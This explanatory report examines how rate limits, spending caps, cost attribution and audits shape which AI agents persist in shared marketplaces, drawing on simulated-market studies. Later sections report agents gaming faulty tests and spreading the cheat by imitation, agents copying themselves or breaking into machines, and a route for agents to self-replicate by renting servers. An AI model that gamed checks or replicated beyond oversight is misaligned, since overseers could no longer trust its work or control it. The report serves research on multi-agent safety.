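# Rate Limits, Spending Caps, Cost Attribution and User Audits as Controls on Populations of AI Agents

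## What it means to control a population of agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step, carries it out with software, reads the result and plans again, so it can book, buy or write code as well as answer questions. When many agents use the same platforms, markets and computing services, the people who run them set rules for all the agents at once. This report covers four kinds of rule: rate limits, which restrict how often an agent may act; spending caps, which restrict how much money it may spend; cost attribution, which traces a cost to whoever caused it; and audits, which let users check what an agent did. These rules also affect which agents people keep, copy or drop, and so change the population over time, even though each rule looks like routine administration.

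Large, deliberately connected networks of agents are still uncommon. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, found in mid-2026 that few organisations connected their agents by design. But agents with different owners still interact through shared codebases and in customer-service chats, where the customer is sometimes another agent.

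### One marketplace, many owners

Suppose a few hundred people each send an agent to a website for second-hand goods. One agent looks for a bicycle, another tries to sell a sofa, and the agents haggle with buyers' and sellers' agents while their owners are at work. A small version of this has already happened. In *Project Deal*, employees at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude buy, sell and negotiate for them in a classified-ads marketplace for one week.

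The owner is the person or organisation that runs an agent, pays for it and is responsible for what it does. Much of the cost is for model tokens, the units of text (often fragments of words) that a language model reads or writes and that providers usually bill by. The agent also makes tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as searching listings, messaging a seller or making a payment. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, notes in its guidance that a tool call incurs both the outside service's fee and the cost of the tokens the model uses to read the result. The returned text then stays in the agent's working context, and the owner pays for it again at every later step. An agent that reads a thousand listings before making an offer can cost far more than the search fees alone.

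A company can send all this traffic through a gateway, a service between agents and the models or tools they call, which can count, price and block calls. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that keeps a running total of spending, in millionths of a dollar, for every combination of user, model and period (a day, a week or a month). Each budget rule specifies a group of users, a set of models, a period, a threshold and the action to take when spending reaches it. Microsoft notes that most gateways handle each request in isolation, under the key of the account that sent it, while a single job by an agent may involve many requests, including retries and requests from helper agents. Unless every call carries a tag that links it to its job, nobody can tell which job incurred the cost.

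### Changing an agent and changing its surroundings

If the haggling becomes excessive, the owner of the bicycle-hunting agent can change that agent by choosing a model with different training, instructing it to send each seller no more than three messages, or taking away its permission to send messages. Alternatively, the operator of the website can limit every account to three messages per seller. The operator's rule is an ecosystem-level control because it changes the environment that all the agents share without changing the agents themselves.

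In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building systems out of agents with deliberately limited abilities and budgets. They separate hard constraints, such as a fixed allowance of computation, from soft ones, such as costs and incentives. A designer can build a fixed allowance into a single agent, or a platform can impose one on every agent that connects.

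Where a limit is applied matters because restraint by one owner can be self-defeating. Reid and colleagues argue that if an organisation configures its agents to use a shared resource sparingly, competitors that don't will soon take what it left. A rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage.

Changing the environment can also alter behaviour across a population while the model stays the same. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents at a time solve arithmetic problems. All of them used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token they wrote. Altered copies of profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. After 25 rounds it had risen to 94% in the market with fines and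 fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. No agent learned the payment rule. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, so it shows that a market rule can change a population's behaviour but gives little idea of how often this happens in real markets.

### How acceptable agents add up to a bad total

Checking each agent separately is not enough, because agents that each behave reasonably may still cause harm together. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. Suppose the pool covers 1,000 requests, and twenty agents each reasonably need 60 requests a day, or 1,200 in total. The pool runs out before the end of the day, and every agent with work left to do stalls, including those that used the service sparingly. Inspecting any single agent would not reveal the problem, because none of them misbehaved.

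*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents working for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is the loss that remains after it cancels or recovers what it can. On a normal day, the agents buy at different times and keep exposure within $250,000. When a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once, each agent's chance of proposing a purchase rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20 per time step, for 50 steps. That works out to about 125 proposals during the alert, compared with about 24 in the rest of the day.

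Every purchase passed its own checks, but the company still exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The factor rose to 9.7 with two hundred agents and 48 with a thousand. This increase is to be expected, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler held the company's tolerance fixed as the fleet grew, so the overshoot rises roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In practice, this means that limits on individual agents don't cap the total unless someone also controls how many agents there are.

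A single running balance for the whole fleet, used to block any purchase that would push the total too high, kept exposure within tolerance in every run, but it allowed only 14% of the purchases proposed during the alert. One company owned all fifty agents and could impose this balance on its own authority, which no single owner could do in a marketplace with hundreds of owners.

### The four controls

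The table lists the four controls. Its last column gives each control's expected effect, inferred from how the control works rather than from experiments.

| Control | What it measures | What it restricts | Who can usually apply it | Expected effect on the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions, requests or model tokens in a given time | The pace and volume of activity | Platforms, model providers, gateway operators | Removes the advantage of sheer volume; favours agents that achieve more per action |
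| Spending cap | Money that an agent, owner or group uses up | Total outlay per task or period | Owners, gateway operators, model providers | Favours agents that are cheap to run, whether they are efficient or merely careless |
| Cost attribution | Which agent and owner caused a cost | Nothing directly; where charging is possible, it moves the cost to the owner | Whoever keeps the accounts, identity records and logs | Makes agents that burden other people more expensive to keep |
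| User-accessible behavioural audit | What an agent actually did or does | Nothing directly; it gives users grounds to complain or leave | Platforms and owners open the records; users do the checking | Agents that treat users badly lose custom, if users look and have an alternative |

Rate limits and spending caps are hard constraints in the sense that Hyland and colleagues use, because they stop or slow the agent at the threshold. Cost attribution and audits depend on how people respond to a bill or a record. An owner who can easily afford the charge may carry on as before, and an audit has no effect if nobody reads it.

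Cost attribution based on bills alone often misses the costs that matter most for a population of agents. If one agent floods a service with requests, everyone else's agents wait longer, but the busy agent's owner pays nothing for the delay. Economists call this an external cost. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats shared computing capacity as a scarce resource with this problem, and recommends pricing that makes agents take into account the congestion they cause.

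### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an environment selects among AI agents has several sources, but the recent safety literature usually cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report describes three ways that groups of agents fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as when two agents working for one household each buy a bicycle when it needs only one. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when sellers' agents keep prices high together.

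Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not;
- network effects, where small changes in agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
- problems of commitment and trust;
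- emergent agency, meaning goals or capabilities that belong to a group and to none of its members;
- multi-agent security, which covers attacks that exploit or target the links between agents.

They define selection pressures as the forces that determine which characteristics thrive in a population and which disappear. They compare training a single model to the development of one organism. Survival and reproduction correspond to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. They also distinguish selection from competition. Agents on the second-hand website compete when they outbid each other, but selection occurs only if an agent adapts or an owner replaces or adjusts one in response. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models the owners' choices with 512 simulated users, who start with different preferences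 about which model to use and how to direct it. Users who do badly tend to imitate those who do well.

Hammond and colleagues worry that selection may favour undesirable traits. Competition could reward deception or spite, especially where success means outperforming a rival. Models may also pick up human biases from their training data, such as assuming that every negotiation is zero-sum. Agents that keep exploiting each other's weaknesses may lead each other to develop capabilities that nobody planned.

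Their recommendations on selection mostly call for research. They want developers to test agents against varied partners and opponents, design environments that reward cooperation, and find out how training data and methods affect an agent's willingness to cooperate. "Environment" here mainly means the settings in which developers train and test agents, rather than the rules of a marketplace. They also call for simulations of selection and for work in evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population. Their closest proposal to the controls in the table appears in their discussion of destabilising dynamics, where they suggest that regulators might limit how many agents interact, through technical restrictions or something like congestion pricing. Elsewhere they propose identifiers for agents, which attribution would need.

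Using rate limits, caps, charges and audits to steer selection therefore goes a step beyond the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. The case for trying it rests on their claim that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough, because capable agents that serve their owners faithfully can still produce disastrous results together.

### Protecting a bill and shaping a population

These controls can protect an owner from a large bill or change which agents prosper, and a control that does one may not do the other.

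Large vendors describe their cost controls almost entirely as ways to limit spending. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends budgets for each cycle, task and day, with automatic cut-offs that stop a runaway agent before it incurs any material cost. Microsoft similarly argues that because the bill arrives late, a control that prevents overspending has to act while the agent is still running. The rate limits in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* have a slightly wider purpose, since they protect a quota that many users share, but they too are meant to keep a service within its available resources.

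A control of this kind may have no effect on the population. If a daily cap stops an agent at six in the evening and the agent resumes the next morning, the mix of agents doesn't change. Selection begins when the owner looks at a month of interrupted work, gives up on that agent and copies a cheaper one. The cap then favours low cost, even if nobody intended it to. Selecting for low cost can make the agents' work worse. Pilgrim and colleagues built a market that charged for tokens, and it filled with agents that gave quick, wrong answers.

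A cap that keeps an owner's bill low does not necessarily keep the agent's behaviour in check. An agent that sends a thousand unwanted messages to sellers may cost its owner very little, so it can stay well under its spending cap while the sellers spend an afternoon dealing with them. If the messages bring in even a few bargains, other owners have a reason to copy the agent.

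## How rules decide which agents persist

Owners who drop some agents and copy others are doing what biologists call selection, and the biological account applies to software with few changes. Pilgrim and colleagues use the version the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, which has three conditions. Members of the population must differ (variation), new members must resemble the ones they came from (heredity), and some types must spread more than others because of how they differ (differential propagation). None of these conditions requires genes, and an agent can be under selection without having any information about that selection.

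### What an agent passes on

An animal inherits genes. An owner who copies a successful bargain-hunting agent copies several things, which come apart easily. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), which covers agents that modify themselves, sorts the parts that can change into four groups:

- the model;
- the context, meaning the agent's instructions and its long-term memory;
- the tools, including skills that the agent has written for itself;
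- the architecture, meaning the software around the model and the way several agents work together.

The inherited part can be very small. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running agents that attracted intense interest from late January 2026. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a set of text files defines each agent's behaviour. One of these files, SOUL.md, holds the agent's personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. *Personality self-replicators* (2026) puts the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another at about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of the framework for free, and the language model usually stays on its provider's servers.

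Agents that use the same model differ mostly in text that an owner can copy in a second and edit at will. This makes heredity looser than it is among animals. An owner can combine one agent's instructions with another's tools. An agent can also pass on what it learned while running, because the owner can copy its memory file too. And if a provider updates a model, every agent built on it may change overnight without selection.

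### The arithmetic of shares

Fitness is the rate at which people keep or copy a type of agent, relative to other types. If we know the fitness of each type, a simple rule gives its share of the population in the next round:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

The average weights each type's fitness by its current share. A type's share grows if its fitness is above this average and shrinks if it is below, and the shares still add up to 100%.

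Suppose 100 agents look for bargains on the second-hand marketplace. At the start, 10 are flooding agents and 90 are careful agents. A flooding agent takes 1,000 actions a day, mostly messages to sellers. Each action has a 1% chance of earning its owner $1, so the agent makes $10 a day on average. A careful agent reads the listings first and takes only 5 actions a day, each with an 80% chance of earning $1, so it makes $4 a day on average. Suppose also that fitness equals earnings, meaning that owners copy each type in proportion to what it makes.

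Average earnings start at 0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × $4 = $4.60. The flooding agents' share after one round is therefore 10% × $10 ÷ $4.60, or about 22%. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

| Round | Share of flooding agents | Average daily earnings per agent | Daily actions by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | $4.60 | about 10,000 |
| 1 | 22% | $5.30 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 41% | $6.46 | about 41,000 |
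| 3 | 63% | $7.81 | about 64,000 |
| 4 | 81% | $8.88 | about 81,000 |

Over four rounds, the owners' earnings nearly double, while traffic on the site grows nearly eightfold. Almost all of the extra traffic is failed attempts. A flooding agent fails 990 times a day, compared with once for a careful agent.

In every round, the ratio of flooding to careful agents grows by a factor equal to the ratio of their earnings, 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. The mix starts at 1 flooding agent to 9 careful ones and reaches about 4.3 to 1 after four rounds. Only the earnings ratio matters, so a rule that halved everybody's earnings would leave the shares in the table unchanged. A limit, a cap, a price or a fee for each identity can change the mix only by changing the earnings ratio.

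*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that selection can work even on a population whose members never reproduce, as long as some types last longer than others. In the marketplace example, suppose owners copy no agents, and in each round they keep all the flooding agents but only 40% of the careful ones. After one round, 10 flooding and 36 careful agents remain, so the flooding share is 22%. After four rounds it is 81%, the same as before, although the population has shrunk from 100 agents to about 12. A control therefore exerts selection pressure even if it only causes owners to give up on some agents.

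Real owners rarely respond as promptly as the example assumes. If only one owner in ten reconsiders in each round, the flooding agents still reach 81%, but they need about forty rounds. Earnings would also change as the mix of agents changed, since flooding agents would chase the same bargains and sellers would stop reading their messages. That could hurt the flooding agents most, or hurt careful agents just as much if sellers ignore everyone. The update rule changes only the shares of types that already exist. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, so new types have to come from somewhere else.

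### Two markets and a neutral comparison

Pilgrim and colleagues supplied new types deliberately. In their simulated markets, each new agent inherited only written instructions.

In each of the 25 rounds, all twenty agents received the same new arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other did not fine errors but charged one unit for every token an agent wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero.

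To replace it, the experimenters' software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model behind every agent, to rewrite that survivor's instructions "with variation". Neither the rewriting model nor the agents were told the payment rule. The agents also had no memory and no feedback, so none of them could have planned for the market.

In the market with fines, an agent needs to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. In the market with token charges, it needs to write no more than 100 tokens per answer. The first agents were right 37% of the time and wrote a little over 300 tokens per answer, so the average agent in both markets initially lost slightly more than 200 units a round. At that rate, it would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

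Such a population could also shift for reasons other than selection. A language model asked to rewrite instructions may introduce biases, such as making them longer. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added a neutral condition with no payments, in which the software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each condition ten times, producing 1,751 sets of instructions in total.

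| | Fines for errors | Charge per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 (mean) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the final population from the largest lineage (mean) | 47% | 93% | 32% |

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. That rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but some of the improvement in the market with fines may well have come from the rewriting model's tendency to write more thorough instructions. The fall in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens is harder to attribute to that tendency, because it went in the opposite direction. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection,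 but they could not distinguish the fourth, the rise in token use under fines, from the neutral condition.

Late in the market with fines, agents' instructions included lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while late in the market with token charges, they included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

A lineage here means all the agents whose instructions descend from one of the twenty founders. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. This happened because the few cheapest agents were copied repeatedly, not because turnover was high, since the neutral condition replaced just as many agents per round and still kept between six and seven lineages. A marketplace that had narrowed this way would probably adapt more slowly if its operator later changed the rule, because it would have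 less variety to draw on, although rewriting would keep adding some.

### Traits that change together

No one in the market with token charges rewarded wrong answers, but they became more common as answers got shorter. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for characteristics that share an underlying cause, so that selecting for one also changes the other.

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Squaring r gives about 0.67, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in accuracy among agents is associated with variation in token use. The correlation stayed between 0.78 and 0.82 in each market and in the neutral condition, which suggests that it comes from the model rather than the payment rules.

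The shared cause is that language models do long multiplications better when they write out the intermediate steps. The experimenters had switched off the "extended thinking" mode, in which the model could have worked through the problem before answering, so instructions that saved tokens did so mostly by cutting those steps.

Pilgrim and colleagues picked arithmetic because they knew of this link in advance. Operators of real platforms will often not know which traits are linked. In two examples the paper cites from research on training, models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved much more broadly, and models trained for human approval flattered people at the expense of accuracy. The links may also differ between models. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game and the better-scoring half of each generation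 survived to advise the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral condition, so bias in how new strategies arose could explain part of the difference. Still, an operator who tests a rule on agents from one provider should be wary of assuming that it will work the same way on agents from other providers.

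A correlation of 0.82 leaves some room for agents that are both cheap and accurate, and a market that priced both traits might select for them. Neither market in the study did, so Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing one as a follow-up. They also acknowledge that the task, market rules and rewriting method are simple and unrealistic, and that they tuned some settings, including the number of agents and rounds, in a pilot. The agents never traded, talked or set prices, so the design is close to an evolutionary algorithm (a standard technique that improves solutions through repeated variation and selection) with profit as the score.

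I think this market differs most from a real one in having no customer to check the answers, so agents are paid in full even for wrong ones. The paper concedes that bad agents are less likely to prosper where somebody verifies the work. Its result should carry over best to jobs where checking an answer costs nearly as much as producing it, or where owners don't bother to check.

### Spread without copying

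In the simulated markets, a trait spread only when somebody copied an agent that had it. Agents that can see each other's work can pick up traits directly from each other, which is faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates. In these experiments, nobody retrained, copied or dropped an agent based on its results.

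Each agent received a programming problem with tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told an agent that could not finish to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test, for instance with code that returned the wrong value for that one input. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

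When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. A platform's description of how it judges work can evidently start a behaviour that imitation then spreads.

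Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Timing made more difference. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of its teammates cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record.

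Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent planted in each network cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

However, the cheating did not spread far beyond the original task. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents behaved honestly on the second problem. Agents in these experiments imitated cheating quickly but passed little of it on to their successors, whereas instructions in a text file last until someone edits them.

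Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Opus 5.5's result doesn't support ranking developers. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

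Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm in which agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. It cautions that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

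Removing an agent may not remove its behaviour, because other agents can imitate it. If a marketplace bans an account that floods it with messages, but other agents can still see that those messages won bargains, they may adopt the tactic without any owner copying it.

### Bred or feral

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels see this as the start of something much more dangerous than spam or arithmetic errors. Their 2026 paper is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The researchers expect the ecosystem scenario to produce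 cheating, parasitism and deception, because even very simple digital organisms have evolved them. Their remedies include controls on who may replicate an AI system.

HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* doesn't regard breeding AI as safe either. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect how easily people can control them, but people select AI for cognitive capacity, and more of it may make a system harder to control.

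The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this overstates how close the danger is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper Boudry wrote with Simon Friederich, which argues that selection becomes less Darwinian the more that agents with foresight direct it. On this view, today's AI is domesticated because companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful systems. AI systems should not develop anything like the selfishness of wild animals unless they "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

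In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers several objections from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They point out that nobody controls copying centrally when anyone can download and modify a model. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals without central control, and that this produced many different breeds. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry accepts this but compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from human purposes. To the objection that capability erodes control, he replies that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters and are no harder to control than before.

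In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) rely partly on precaution, arguing that regulators should act before the evidence is complete if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour in tests, which may never reveal a rare catastrophic failure. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say that it opens the way to the ecosystem case.

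Both sides agree that unsupervised replication would be dangerous, and they disagree mainly about how near it is. Much of the harm that concerns a platform operator can happen without it. The market that charged for tokens was a breeder scenario, with a rule that humans wrote, and it still filled up with agents that gave wrong answers. In the flooding example, the owners get exactly what they select for, and the sellers are harmed. Domestication gives some reassurance that agents will not turn on their owners, but much less that they will not harm other people.

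Boudry's comparison with dog breeds is also weaker when many owners share one platform. Breeds diverged because their breeders wanted different things, whereas a single payment rule pushes every owner's agents in the same direction. In the simulated market with token charges, such a rule usually left one surviving lineage.

### Agents that reproduce on their own

The closest thing to a field test of the ecosystem case is Spore.fun, an experiment that the developer Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed its core developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total valuation reached $500,000, the agent's code created offspring with randomly altered settings, such as how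 often to post. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

Reproduction worked as designed. The original agent had two children, and the following generations numbered six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 none of the thirteen descendants was still running, but the original agent was, with a token valued at $1.1 million.

Automated "sniper" traders did much of the damage by buying up a new agent's token the moment it launched, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers responded by spreading each launch across seven candidate tokens, and later by having the agent abandon any launch with suspicious early trading. Hu and Rong call this a co-evolutionary arms race, but people wrote the defences, so it is weak evidence that the agents themselves adapted. Success also depended heavily on bursts of speculation in the tokens, which had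 little to do with any inherited setting.

The agents were less independent than the project's slogans implied. The developers kept a switch that could terminate any of them, and X could suspend their accounts. X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, but this probably did not constrain the original agent much, since it posted 17,232 times between January and April 2025, or roughly 140 times a day.

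Spore.fun therefore supports Boudry's claim that it is hard for agents to survive unsupervised, at least with the models of early 2025. Thirteen descendants of one design are too few to settle the question, and models have improved a great deal since.

*Personality self-replicators* argues that AI agents now have an easier way to replicate than copying a large model, which means moving about a terabyte of data out of a company that guards it. An OpenClaw agent would only have to rent a server, install the free framework and upload its own text files, while continuing to call a commercial model over the internet. Agents that did this well would spread, and edits to their files would introduce variation among them. The post compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses: scams, spam and stolen computing, but probably not a threat to civilisation.

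Such an agent would still depend on other people's services. According to the post, someone could cut it off through its hosting company, model provider or payment system, or by exploiting security flaws in the framework. Each of these methods becomes less dependable if agents can switch to open models, decentralised hosting and new cryptocurrencies.

Partial enforcement could make matters worse. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect containment to the overuse of antibiotics, because both leave behind whatever can evade the control, and Boudry quotes them with approval on this point. The same reasoning applies to agents that people own. If a marketplace catches most flooding agents but misses those that vary their wording, owners will copy the ones it misses.

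### When selection calls for controls

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines it in measurable terms. They propose assessing five properties of a system. The table applies them to Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, to Spore.fun and to an ordinary marketplace where people own the agents.

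| Property | Simulated markets | Spore.fun | Marketplace with human owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new agents without a person | Yes, through the experiment's software | Yes, at a $500,000 valuation | No, owners create them |
| Something heritable persists | Written instructions | A file of settings | Instructions, memory files, tools |
| Source of variation | A model rewrites instructions | Random changes to settings | Owners' edits and agents' own notes |
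| Selection pressure | Bankruptcy | Token price and computing bills | Owners' profits |
| Access to the outside world | None beyond submitting answers | Social media, a crypto wallet, rented computing | Listings, messages, payments |

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records showing which instructions, memories and tools each version came from. Their thresholds for release are mostly prohibitions and safeguards, and no numerical level of selection triggers them. They include bans on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves unsupervised, as well as shutdown tests and signed versions that someone can revoke.

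These measures suit a system like Spore.fun, where agents reproduce themselves. In a marketplace where people do all the copying, flooding agents could still grow from 10% to 81% of the population in four rounds, even if the marketplace complied with every measure.

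## Rate limits

A rate limit works against flooding by lowering what it earns.

### The token bucket

Many services enforce rate limits with an algorithm called a token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to act and are unrelated to model tokens, so "permits" is a clearer name. The marketplace keeps one bucket for each account and sets its capacity (the most permits it can hold) and its refill rate (how quickly new permits arrive). Each action uses one permit.

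Suppose the capacity is 20 and the refill rate is 100 permits a day, or one every 14.4 minutes. A morning for the bicycle-hunting agent might then go like this:

1. The agent did nothing overnight, so its bucket is full, with 20 permits.
2. At 8:00 it finds a batch of new listings and sends 20 messages within a minute. The site accepts them all, and the bucket is now empty.
3. The agent tries to send a 21st message. The site refuses it, usually with the standard web error 429, "Too Many Requests".
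4. About 14 minutes later one permit arrives, and the agent can send one message. If it waits instead, the bucket fills up again by about 12:48, and any permits that arrive after that are lost.

Over any period of t days, the account can take at most 20 + 100t actions, which is 120 in one day and 3,020 in thirty. The refill rate of 100 per day sets the long-run volume, and the capacity of 20 sets the largest burst. An operator who instead allowed 100 actions per day and reset the count at midnight would allow much larger bursts, because an agent could take 100 actions just before midnight and another 100 just after.

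Agents handle refusals differently. Mathub is a site where bots can write to a forum and a wiki. Its documentation, *Rate Limiting*, says that the site's responses include how many requests remain and when the count resets, so a well-designed agent can plan around the limit. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. When these agents hit the platform's limits, their scheduled sessions kept running without producing anything visible, and sometimes a person had to step in. The owner presumably still pays for the model tokens, which is a reason to drop agents that handle refusals badly.

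### What to count

A bucket can count things other than actions. Amazon's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes limits on how many requests each user of AgentCore, the company's service for running agents, can make, how many model tokens they can use and how long their connections can stay open. An agent stuck retrying a failed call makes many requests. An agent that reasons at length may make few requests but use many model tokens, and a long research session can hold a connection open while sending almost nothing.

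The unit a rate limit counts affects which agents it restricts most. A flooding agent that sends 1,000 copies of a 20-token message a day and ignores the replies writes 20,000 model tokens. A careful agent might read 40,000 before making a single offer, so a limit on model tokens could restrict the careful agent more than the flooding one.

Operators can also set separate limits for different types of action. Mathub allows each bot 60 requests a minute by default, but only 10 writes to the forum and 5 to the wiki. Lower limits on writing make sense because a bot's posts take up other people's time, while its reading barely affects them. The second-hand marketplace could allow thousands of listing views a day but only a few dozen messages.

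Some rules depend on the order of actions as well as their number. AgentCore's gateway can check each request against what the agent has already done in the same session. It can require steps in a set order, or block a bank transfer unless the account number matches the one an earlier lookup returned. In the marketplace, such a rule might let an agent message a seller only after opening the listing, and not again until the seller replies. That would restrict flooding without restricting an agent that has many genuine conversations. But the gateway checks one session at a time, so an agent might escape some of these rules by starting a new session.

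Amazon applies its limits per second and per minute. Such short windows stop a runaway agent quickly but allow a lot of activity over a day. Mathub's limit of 10 forum writes a minute, for example, allows 14,400 a day.

### What the limit does to flooding

A limit of 100 actions a day cuts a flooding agent's average earnings from $10 a day to $1. A careful agent takes only 5 actions a day, so it still earns $4. The ratio of flooding agents to careful ones therefore falls by a factor of four each round. At a limit of 400, both types earn $4 a day. The table starts from the same mix as before, with 10 flooding agents and 90 careful ones.

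| Daily limit per agent | Flooding agent's daily earnings | Careful agent's daily earnings | Flooding share after four rounds | Daily actions by 100 agents after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $4 | 81% | about 81,000 |
| 600 | $6 | $4 | 36% | about 22,000 |
| 400 | $4 | $4 | 10% | about 4,500 |
| 200 | $2 | $4 | 0.7% | about 630 |
| 100 | $1 | $4 | 0.04% | about 500 |

A limit of 600 cuts each flooding agent's activity by 40%, but flooding still earns more than care and still spreads, reaching 81% in about nine rounds instead of four. The delay gives sellers time to complain and the operator time to tighten the rule, but only a limit below 400 reverses the spread.

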